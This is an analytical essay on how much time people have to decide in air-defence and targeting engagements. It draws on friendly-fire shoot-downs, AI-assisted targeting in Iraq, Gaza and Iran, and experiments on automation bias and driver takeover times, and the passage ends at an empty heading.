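Nobody can give a command decision time for this shot, because the man whose order caused it thought the decision to fire was still to come. Another minute before he gave the order would have helped only if he had used it to remember which mode the batteries were in. An army board thought he could have stopped the engagement after launch, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair and a product of hindsight. He doubts the crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

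After this, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This rule would have interrupted both mistakes. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

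### Hawley's explanation

Hawley had been warning the army since 1992, when he wrote a paper on what automation would do to air defence crews. The army had just used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in the first Gulf War, and there were already stories of near misses on friendly aircraft. He recalls that a technical specialist on the 2003 inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The early forecast makes his explanation more credible than one devised after the accidents, although this account of it is his own.

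Hawley gives three causes for the shoot-downs. The army trusted the system naively and told its crews to trust it too. It trained them too briefly, mostly through what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills", so they had little practice with odd or ambiguous tracks. It also had them watch a machine that was nearly always right and step in on the rare occasions when it was wrong, a job that people do badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help after the shoot-downs, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

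A supervisor who has only been monitoring the system has to use part of the minute to work out who is in the air and where, which an operator who has followed every track himself already roughly knows. The supervisor may also not understand the system well enough to suspect a false track. Two crews with 60 seconds each can therefore have very different amounts of usable time. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

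The army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, and commanders oversee engagements more closely. But Hawley says that training has not become much longer, that soldiers still leave the job before they are really good at it, and that similar mistakes still occur in tests, particularly when something unexpected happens. He does not say how often these mistakes occur, or compare the error rates of well and poorly trained crews, so readers cannot tell from his account how many mistakes better training would prevent. He relies on experience and on research into how people supervise machines, including laboratory studies of automation bias.

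He does not want people to approve every shot either. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators may be overwhelmed, and a crew that trusts the machine too little can lose the battle by interfering. He recommends that crews learn through experience when to trust the system, which takes months or years and has to happen before an engagement.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences expected retaliation. At 06:12 local time a Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran. About three minutes later an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit it with the first of two missiles, and all 176 people on board died.

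General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He was speaking for the organisation that shot down the airliner, so his ten-second figure is weaker evidence than the Vincennes tapes. Like the "less than a minute" given for Rogers, it also covers only the last part of the flight.

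The ten-second decision time matters less in the Iranian investigators' explanation. They said the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, so the directions it showed were more than 100 degrees off. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like something approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval.

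With more time, he might have reached the centre, where somebody could have compared his report with the civil flights. A radar that is wrong about direction can still measure height and speed correctly, so he might also have noticed that the target kept climbing, which an attacking cruise missile would be unlikely to do. But watching the target's direction for longer would only have confirmed his mistake, because that reading was wrong.

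The rules put both the operator and the centre above him in the loop, but he was physically able to fire without the centre's approval. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 put much of the responsibility on senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack. They had hours to decide whether to close it, and closing it would have protected the flight even with the radar misaligned.

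### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2025, the US Navy published its findings on the most recent of these cases. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another while defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a partial timeline from the investigation. All times are in GMT on 21 December. The carrier's aircraft set off to attack Yemen at about 17:00. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis retaliated earlier than the crew expected. Between 23:25 and 23:26, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two jets returning to the carrier. It also targeted a third jet but did not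 fire.

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg thought the two jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system labelled the jets "unknown". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The IFF equipment was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know.

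How much a crew can infer from an unanswered IFF query depends on how often the equipment fails to get an answer from friendly aircraft. Suppose that an unknown contact is as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that a missile never answers. If the equipment fails to get an answer from only one friendly jet in 100, silence leaves about a 1 percent chance that the contact is friendly. If it fails with half of them, the chance is 33 percent. A crew who believe their equipment is that reliable when it actually misses half of friendly jets will be far too confident that the contact is a missile. Repeating the query for another 30 seconds could make them even more confident.

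The released report is heavily redacted, and press accounts of it do not say how many seconds the captain had to decide. At 23:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The strike group's watch officer then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Delaying the first launch by a minute or two might have given the warning time to get through, but nobody managed to stop the second missile, which came about a minute after the first.

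Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* adds an unconfirmed account that one of the cruiser's operators recognised the jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. If this is true, he could have saved the aircraft by speaking up.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) blames the shoot-down on too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when they see a mistake) on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention a shortage of time. The Gettysburg had been with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. The vice admiral who signed off the investigation wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

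The investigators were much harsher about the captain than Crowe had been about Rogers. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against everything the crew could have known, while Crowe asked what was prudent "given what was in his mind at the time". Crowe's standard is much more lenient towards a captain who has false information and little time. By their own standard, the investigators would probably have faulted Rogers too, because his adviser's console showed the correct altitude.

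### Bode and Watts on 28 systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has already weakened human control while diplomats debate future weapons. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied four failures in detail: Iran Air 655, the Patriot shoot-downs, Ukraine International Airlines 752, and Malaysia Airlines 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

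Bode and Watts call control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast, the task too complex or the demands on them too great. Their control over specific targeting decisions has also become less meaningful over time as machines have taken over more tasks. Bode and Watts think armed forces have quietly come to accept this reduced role as normal, and that this acceptance could weaken any future treaty. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output.

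The accidents support these conditions fairly well. The Patriot director didn't have the first condition in mind when he ordered the launchers to ready. The Gettysburg's crew lacked the second, almost four years after Bode and Watts published their list. The crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to trust the system, which is close to the opposite of the third. None of the conditions is a length of time. They are also broad enough that almost any mistaken shoot-down would breach at least one, so a new accident that fits them is only weak evidence for them.

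Their claim about change over time is harder to establish. Control may well have declined, but four failures can't show that it has. A catalogue can show that systems have gained automated features, but not that operators correct the machine less often than they used to. Dowding already considered identification the hardest task of his filter room in 1940, when people did nearly all of the work. Showing a decline would require comparing how well crews in different decades told friend from enemy in raids of similar difficulty.

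Bode and Watts consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use decisive, whereas Wood would accept tight limits set in advance. The shoot-down of the F/A-18 over Iraq is good evidence for Bode and Watts's view. Commanders had set a limit in advance by ordering launchers kept on standby, but it failed when one man misunderstood what lifting it would do. The shoot-down of Flight 752 is better evidence for Wood's view, since officials could have prevented it by closing the airspace.

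### Decisions that nobody investigates

All these inquiries followed a mistake. When a crew correctly identifies a missile in 40 seconds and shoots it down, there is usually no public inquiry, so historians have no timeline of the decision. Studying only accidents can therefore make quick decisions look more dangerous than they are.

If crews made 900 decisions in under a minute and 100 more slowly, and one in every hundred was wrong in both groups, there would be nine hasty mistakes and one slow one. The ten accident reports alone would show haste in nine cases, even though haste made no difference to the error rate. Real fast and slow decisions are even harder to compare, because crews tend to decide quickly when a threat is close and information is poor, and they might make more mistakes in those conditions even with plenty of time.

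The Vincennes report contains some of the missing cases. On 18 April 1988, eleven weeks before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, USS Wainwright fired at an aircraft that kept closing and ignored repeated warnings. The aircraft was an Iranian F-4 fighter, and the missiles damaged it. Rogers relied on much the same signs when he decided to fire in July. On 2 July another American ship warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing. Caution also had risks, as an incident near Dubai in June showed. USS Halyburton was challenging an aircraft when a British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed, and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

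Inquiries also follow decisions that come too late. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. Rogers operated under those revised rules. The Air Force's response to the Patriot shoot-downs pushed crews the other way, towards asking permission before firing. In both cases, the rules changed more in response to the latest disaster than to any count of how often crews decided correctly.

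The available counts are too crude to give a reliable error rate. Hawley counts two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion as attacks on friendly aircraft, a high rate but from a very small sample. The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks required a quick decision or how many friendly aircraft the crews correctly left alone. More than 30 American surface warships have taken part in that fighting. Aegis ships can record their successful engagements as well as their accidents, so the Navy could probably measure how long its captains took when they decided correctly.

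## Approving targets with computer and AI help, 1991 to 2026

In air strikes, the attacking headquarters often sets its own pace, so staff who approve a target in seconds may be choosing to hurry. Since 1991, armed forces have used computers, and lately AI, to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. Armed forces and their critics report times ranging from three days to 20 seconds, largely because the figures cover different parts of the process.

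### The three-day cycle and the Scuds

In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition ran its bombing from a daily *air tasking order*, which listed each unit's targets, attack times and weapons. Staff started on each order about two days before it took effect, and the order covered one day's flying, so a new target normally waited two to three days. That was the nominal length of the planning cycle and does not show how long anyone deliberated. Staff spent much of the time arranging tankers, escorts and radar jamming, and lawyers had time to look at the target list before any aircraft took off.

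The cycle suited attacks on bridges and bunkers, but not on Iraq's Scuds, ballistic missiles which crews fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia from large trucks. A crew could drive off within about ten minutes of a launch, so the coalition kept aircraft circling over the launch areas, and a pilot who saw a launch could attack without waiting for the next order. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. By the usual count, aircrews sighted launchers 42 times and located them well enough to drop bombs on eight of those occasions.

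If a launcher drives off at speed $v$, the area in which it could be after a time $t$ is at most

$$\text{area} = \pi (v t)^2$$

A Scud truck moving at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere within about 20 square miles after 5 minutes, 79 after 10 and 314 after 20. Roads narrow the search, while darkness and decoys make it harder. Aircraft that had to wait two days for an order had no chance against a Scud. But in 34 of the 42 sightings, the aircraft was already there and the crew could not find the truck, so faster approval would not have helped.

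### Forty-five minutes in Baghdad

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military had a separate, faster process for "time-sensitive" targets. On 7 April it received word that Saddam Hussein, perhaps with one or both of his sons, was meeting people in a house in Baghdad's al-Mansur district. A B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the house. Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the bombs hit 45 minutes after the word that Saddam might have entered (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Conduct of the Air War*). The bomber's weapons officer, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Swan, said the crew's share was 12 minutes from receiving the mission (quoted in Garamone 2003, *B-1B Crew Details Mission Against Leadership Target*, a US military press service story).

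Both figures are for this one strike and come from officers who were proud of its speed. If they are right, everyone else had about 33 minutes to interpret the tip, plan the attack and pass it up the chain of command for a decision. Neither account breaks down those 33 minutes, so the commander may have spent twenty minutes on the decision or only thirty seconds.

Some of the legal work was done before the 45 minutes began. McChrystal had told reporters four days earlier that urgent targets had to meet criteria set in advance, and that each still got a legal review, though a much faster one. The estimate of civilian harm also had to be made within the 45 minutes, and a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate was inadequate because there was too little time.

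The bombs killed about 18 civilians. Saddam survived, and residents said they had seen no sign of him or his government there. The tip reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone that could be located only to within 100 metres, an area of 31,400 square metres. The bombs had a published accuracy of 13 metres. Swan checked the coordinates three times, but this could only show that the bombs would go where somebody had told him to send them. He assumed a controller on the ground had seen the target, saying "he had to be there for us to get the coordinates".

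Another hour might have produced a better estimate of who lived nearby, but it would not have made the phone's position any more exact. Even a better estimate might not have stopped the attack. Two days earlier, American bombs aimed at Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali, had killed 17 civilians in Basra, but he too survived. Human Rights Watch thinks the estimate for that strike had allowed for heavy civilian losses because the target was so valuable.

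The same war allows a rough comparison of slow and fast approval. For planned targets, staff estimated civilian harm many months ahead and briefed superiors, up to the president, on about two dozen of the riskiest. Human Rights Watch, which spent a month investigating in Iraq, found that this mostly worked. The military also launched 50 quickly planned strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. The four that Human Rights Watch examined killed 42 civilians. Haste can't explain the whole difference, because leaders, unlike ministry buildings, move around and may give their phones to someone else.

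These failures should have made the Americans doubt the method long before the fiftieth strike, but the military had sped up its attacks without speeding up its checks on whether they had worked. An official at Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing strikes afterwards was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting.

### Five minutes in Ukraine

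Earlier artillery computers mainly calculated how to aim and drew up fire plans. Ukrainian programs such as GIS Arta also help choose which gun should fire. An observer or drone operator enters the target's position, and the software works out which guns are in range and free. In popular accounts, GIS Arta cuts the wait for fire from about 20 minutes to one or two. These accounts rarely include the point at which timing began, and without mission logs to check it against, the figure is best treated as a supplier's claim.

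An unnamed observer of the war, quoted by the trade news site Army Technology, puts the "decision cycle" in both armies at five minutes at the tactical level and 30 minutes at the operational level. This is one person's impression of what is typical. The observer doesn't say what starts or ends the cycle, or whether it includes any legal check.

If the five minutes run from the sighting of a target to the first shell, that speed is not new. Parham's demonstration in 1941 brought 144 guns to bear in that time, and the best-equipped American crews of the 1970s took less than half as long in exercises. If the five minutes cover only the commander's thinking, they are longer than the roughly four minutes Captain Rogers had after he first heard of the aircraft approaching the Vincennes. The observer also predicts that everything will eventually happen "in milliseconds", but sending data that fast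 would not shorten a shell's flight.

Software can assign guns without reducing human control. If an officer has already decided to attack, it makes little moral difference whether a clerk or a computer picks the battery. The software matters more if it sends the mission straight to the guns and only the observer has judged the target.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used its exercises since about 2020 to develop the Maven Smart System. The software collects satellite images and other sensor data, uses image recognition to highlight possible targets, and passes proposed strikes along the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the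 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Probasco relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. She leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so readers cannot tell whether the corps matched the older cell in targets per day, minutes per target or accuracy. The figure shows a hundredfold cut in staff but does not show how long anyone took to approve a target.

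The effect on human control depends on what the other 1,980 people used to do. If they copied coordinates from one system to another, the software has freed the officers to think. But some of them probably also caught mistakes while copying. An exercise may not reveal the loss of those checks, because the units fire at practice targets that nobody lives in. According to Probasco, the general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting had become.

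Army leaders now hope for a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. This is a goal, and nobody has reported reaching it. It implies that

$$\text{seconds per decision} = 3.6 \times \text{number of people deciding}$$

One officer approving every target would have 3.6 seconds for each. If all 20 people in the cell decided separately and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. Allowing five minutes per decision would take 84 people, still a small fraction of 2,000. An army that saved so many staff could assign a few of them to check targets.

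The software does leave room for such checks. It follows the army's existing approval procedure, and the exercises include narrowing the list to lawful targets, so at least some of the legal review happens within the process. Soldiers also noticed when the image recognition got worse after the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to correct it. They would be less likely to notice such a problem if they had 3.6 seconds for each target.

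### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most quoted decision time in this debate comes from *'Lavender'*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage".

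The 20 seconds are B.'s own recollection of how long he usually took, not a measured time or an average for the army. They cover only the step in which he made sure that the person was male, usually by listening to the person's voice, because the militant groups have no women in their military wings. If the person was male, B. could approve the bombing, subject to a separate check of the likely civilian deaths.

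Commanders had made the more important decisions earlier. Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind them. It did so after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90 percent correct. Two sources said that officers could also accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, reports that an order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths was issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack. The law requires a judgement about civilian deaths for each strike, but a limit set in advance had largely replaced it.

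B.'s check could catch a mistake only if the person was a woman, so it could not catch most of them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people on the list are wrongly marked and two of those 10 are women. The check removes the two women, which leaves eight wrong names among 98. Listening for 40 seconds instead of 20 would still leave eight. According to B., the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who then passed the check. To catch that mistake, B. needed to ask who was using the phone and to have enough time to find out.

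B. probably could have spent longer on each check. He did "dozens" a day. Sixty checks would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, or five hours at five minutes each. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. Fifty of them, working five hours a day, could have given all 37,000 people five minutes each in about 12 days. The officers may have had too much other work for this, but the militants were at home in bed and did not force a quick decision. B. said that superiors kept shouting for more targets. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept some mistakes.

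The Israeli military denies most of this. In a reply to The Guardian, which had received the same accounts, the IDF said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. In that reply, the IDF did not mention the 20 seconds or say how long an examination takes. A description of the rules is also weak evidence against officers who say their units worked differently.

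One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a private lecture from 2023, which Abraham obtained on video. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He may have meant a different program from Lavender, but the software he described did predict who is a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

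The New York Times account draws on more sources, with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It partly supports each side. Like the military, the reporters describe Lavender as a database of suspected militants. They found that checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. On this evidence, B.'s figure of 20 seconds is believable for some units in the first weeks, but not for the whole army.

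Eight officers also told the newspaper that hours often passed between the estimate of civilian harm and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take more than an hour, and officers often skipped it for lack of time or staff, although in this case they had seven hours to do it.

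In the same campaign, an officer could spend only 20 seconds checking a target's identity, and the strike could follow hours later, when the information was out of date. Both the short check and the delay are failures of what Article 36 calls "timely human judgement". Making each officer check for longer would not have helped the two women unless somebody had also looked again just before the attack.

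### A thousand targets in a day

Published figures for the 2026 US war against Iran give the number of targets struck, not how long commanders took to approve them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to an update from the head of Central Command, cited in a report on the army's use of AI by CSET, Probasco's research centre.

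A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long each approval took, because many people can work on different targets at once. Staff may also have prepared much of the first day's list months before the war, as they did in 2003, so the legal review of those targets could have been slow and thorough. A target that Maven found that morning might have had a few minutes of review. The total includes both kinds of target, and a higher total does not show the share of each.

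CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, which looks low. American and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs in the 2003 war. Even spread over a full month, that is about 970 a day, or nearly ten for each of 100 targets. At four bombs per target, the number dropped on the house in al-Mansur, the average would have been over 240 targets a day. Comparing a first day with an average also makes the newer system look better. The increase could still be tenfold if CSIS is counting only targets that a single staff could process, but that wouldn't show that people decided ten times faster.

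*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, which supplies much of Maven's software. It also objects to treating "AI" as one thing. Software that spots vehicles in satellite images can fail in different ways from a language model that summarises reports, and an officer needs different checks for each. Maven appears to have included both in Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants Congress to set a minimum decision time, cites press reports that the military used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven.

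ARI argues that speed and volume make targeting errors harder to catch, and says that such errors occurred in Iran. Its evidence includes a letter of 11 March in which senators questioned the Secretary of Defense about a bombed school and other civilian casualties. The letter does not show whether Maven had suggested the school as a target or how long an officer had examined it.

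## Experiments and exercises on deciding under time pressure

Researchers can test how extra time affects decisions by giving people the same problem with different amounts of time and counting the right answers. Logs and inquiries cannot show what an officer would have done with another minute. Most experiments in this debate instead keep the time fixed and change something else, such as the display or the software.

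### The Navy's programme after the Vincennes

The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress after the captain of the Stark did not fire at an attacker and the captain of the Vincennes fired at an airliner, according to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). The researchers therefore wrote scenarios in which an approaching aircraft could plausibly be an attacker or an airliner. Officers generally treat an aircraft below 10,000 feet as more of a threat and one above 20,000 feet as no threat, but many aircraft fly in between. An officer with complete data would use about twelve clues like altitude, and two or three of them are seldom enough to identify the aircraft. When several aircraft approach at once, nobody can remember all the clues.

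Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced officers in early simulator tests confused contact numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and attributed their own warnings to the wrong contact. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later. The Vincennes crew had also mistaken a climbing aircraft for a descending one.

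The researchers then built an extra display and tested it with eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, who helps the captain fight the ship. Each team played four scenarios with many contacts and little time, two with the ship's usual displays and two with the new one added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either arrangement. The new display plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, listed the responses that the ship's orders called for, and set out the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, but left the decision to the officers.

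The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the right contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. These teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but they did not warn aircraft or point targeting radars at them more often.

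Since the scenarios ran at the same speed with either display, the teams got more done in the same time because they could see the relevant facts sooner. This is good evidence that the time needed depends on equipment as well as people. The evidence about mistaken shoot-downs is weaker. The officers thought the display would help prevent them, but the results do not include how many friendly or neutral aircraft each team fired on. The researchers were also testing their own design on only a few teams. They never gave a team half or twice the time, so they could not tell how much of the officers' trouble came from time pressure.

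### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

The new display followed a theory of how experts decide, based largely on studies of firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult fire, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. Fewer than 12 percent of these points showed any sign that he had compared two or more options. At over 80 percent, he recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew the usual response.

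Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. A commander who sees smoke of a certain colour at a certain height may know at once what is burning and what to do about it. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the plan. If he finds a flaw, he tries to fix it, and he looks for another plan only if he can't. He uses the first plan that will work, even if a better one exists.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, adds that the commanders made more than 80 percent of these decisions in less than a minute. The researchers estimated these times from interviews, mostly about fires in the previous year, and the commanders could easily have misremembered how long a decision took. The researchers also partly inferred the decision points, because the commanders rarely thought of themselves as choosing between alternatives. However, leading questions probably don't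 explain why the commanders so rarely reported such choices. Klein had expected to find at least some deliberate comparison, and the interviewers looked for signs of it first, asking about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

Findings on naval officers were similar. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis in which 87 percent of the information that captains and tactical action officers exchanged to assess a situation involved matching the situation to something they had seen before. In the same analysis, the officers chose 94 percent of their actions by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. According to Klein, officers in real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers compared options less than 5 percent of the time.

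If this is how experts decide, a captain who gives an order within seconds may have done most of his thinking before command decision time began, while working out what the aircraft was. But recognition depends on the cues, and the crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for an F-14 diving to attack. Klein's firefighter study can't show how often such quick judgements are wrong, because researchers in this field usually study tasks with no agreed right answer and take the experts' own practice as the standard.

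Klein's group did test the accuracy of first ideas in chess, where stronger players can judge the moves. They showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves playable (16 percent), and 41 of the 64 first ideas were playable (64 percent). The players' first ideas were therefore four times as likely to be playable as random legal moves, but more than a third were still unplayable. An officer looking at a radar picture also cannot count on seeing everything where it really is, as a chess player can.

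Klein expects people to compare options rather than rely on recognition when they are novices, have plenty of time, or must justify the choice to others. Weighing an attack's likely civilian deaths against its military value arguably meets the last condition, since the law requires a commander to be able to defend the decision. The firefighter report also mentions two earlier experiments in which training people to compare options systematically helped when they had enough time but made no clear difference when time was short.

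### Accepting the computer's answer

An officer may also decide quickly because a computer has already proposed the answer. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. This tendency is called *automation bias*, and she thought time pressure could make it worse. Her paper relies mainly on other people's research.

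In a well-known experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an aid that told them when to respond, and it was nearly always right. When it missed something, they responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. The gauges were always accurate, so the students with the aid could have done just as well by reading them.

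The participants were students, and no lives were at stake. The experiment compared people with and without an aid but did not vary how much time they had, so it supports the first part of Cummings's argument much better than the second.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain studied a task closer to military targeting in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them towards urgent targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and situational awareness dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

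That figure is consistent with queueing theory. Raids waited an average of 2 minutes for the air defence commander, who was busy two-thirds of the time. If raids came often enough to keep him busy 90 percent of the time, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 9 minutes. But the missile experiment measured workload, so it doesn't show how often an overworked operator accepts a bad recommendation.

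### Drivers taking back control

The figures of three and seven seconds that appear in the debate come from studies of drivers who have to take over from an automated car. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite these studies partly because there is little research on weapon operators. They interpret the studies as showing that a driver with less than about three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness of the traffic, and that the gains from more time level off after about seven. They propose five seconds, which lies between the two.

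*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, fits the seven seconds well. The researchers showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and said whether each was faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

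So even for one person looking at one road, the time needed depends on what they have to judge. Seven seconds was nearly long enough to tell where the cars were, but too short to tell what they were doing. An air defence crew needs to know both where a contact is and what it is doing, and changes in its speed and height are often the best clue to what it is.

Other driving studies measured how soon people took the controls, which is a different interval. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found average times from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and later when they were holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over in a simulator with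 no emergency, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

These times depend partly on the deadline. A driver who has to act within three seconds will usually do so, whether or not that is enough time. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave some drivers 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle and others 7. The drivers with 5 seconds decided sooner, but generally less well. The study makes the kind of comparison that the Navy experiment lacked, but it covers only two time limits and one kind of emergency.

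A driver's task differs from an air defence officer's in ways that affect the time needed:

- The driver looks through a windscreen at real cars. The officer sees symbols that sensors, software and other people have produced, and any of these may be wrong.
- A driver seldom has to work out whether the car ahead intends to kill him. For the officer this is usually the main question.
- Most drivers have braked and steered thousands of times. Few officers have ever had to decide whether to fire at a real aircraft.
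- Braking is often a fairly safe choice for a driver who is unsure. The officer has no equivalent, because firing may kill passengers and waiting may lose the ship.

Most of these differences suggest that the officer needs longer than the driver, but one suggests the officer may need less time. The drivers in many of these studies had been reading or playing a game, while an officer on watch may have followed the aircraft for several minutes and need only a few more seconds to decide. Researchers would have to test officers to know how their decision times compare with the drivers'.

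### The DASH trials of 2025

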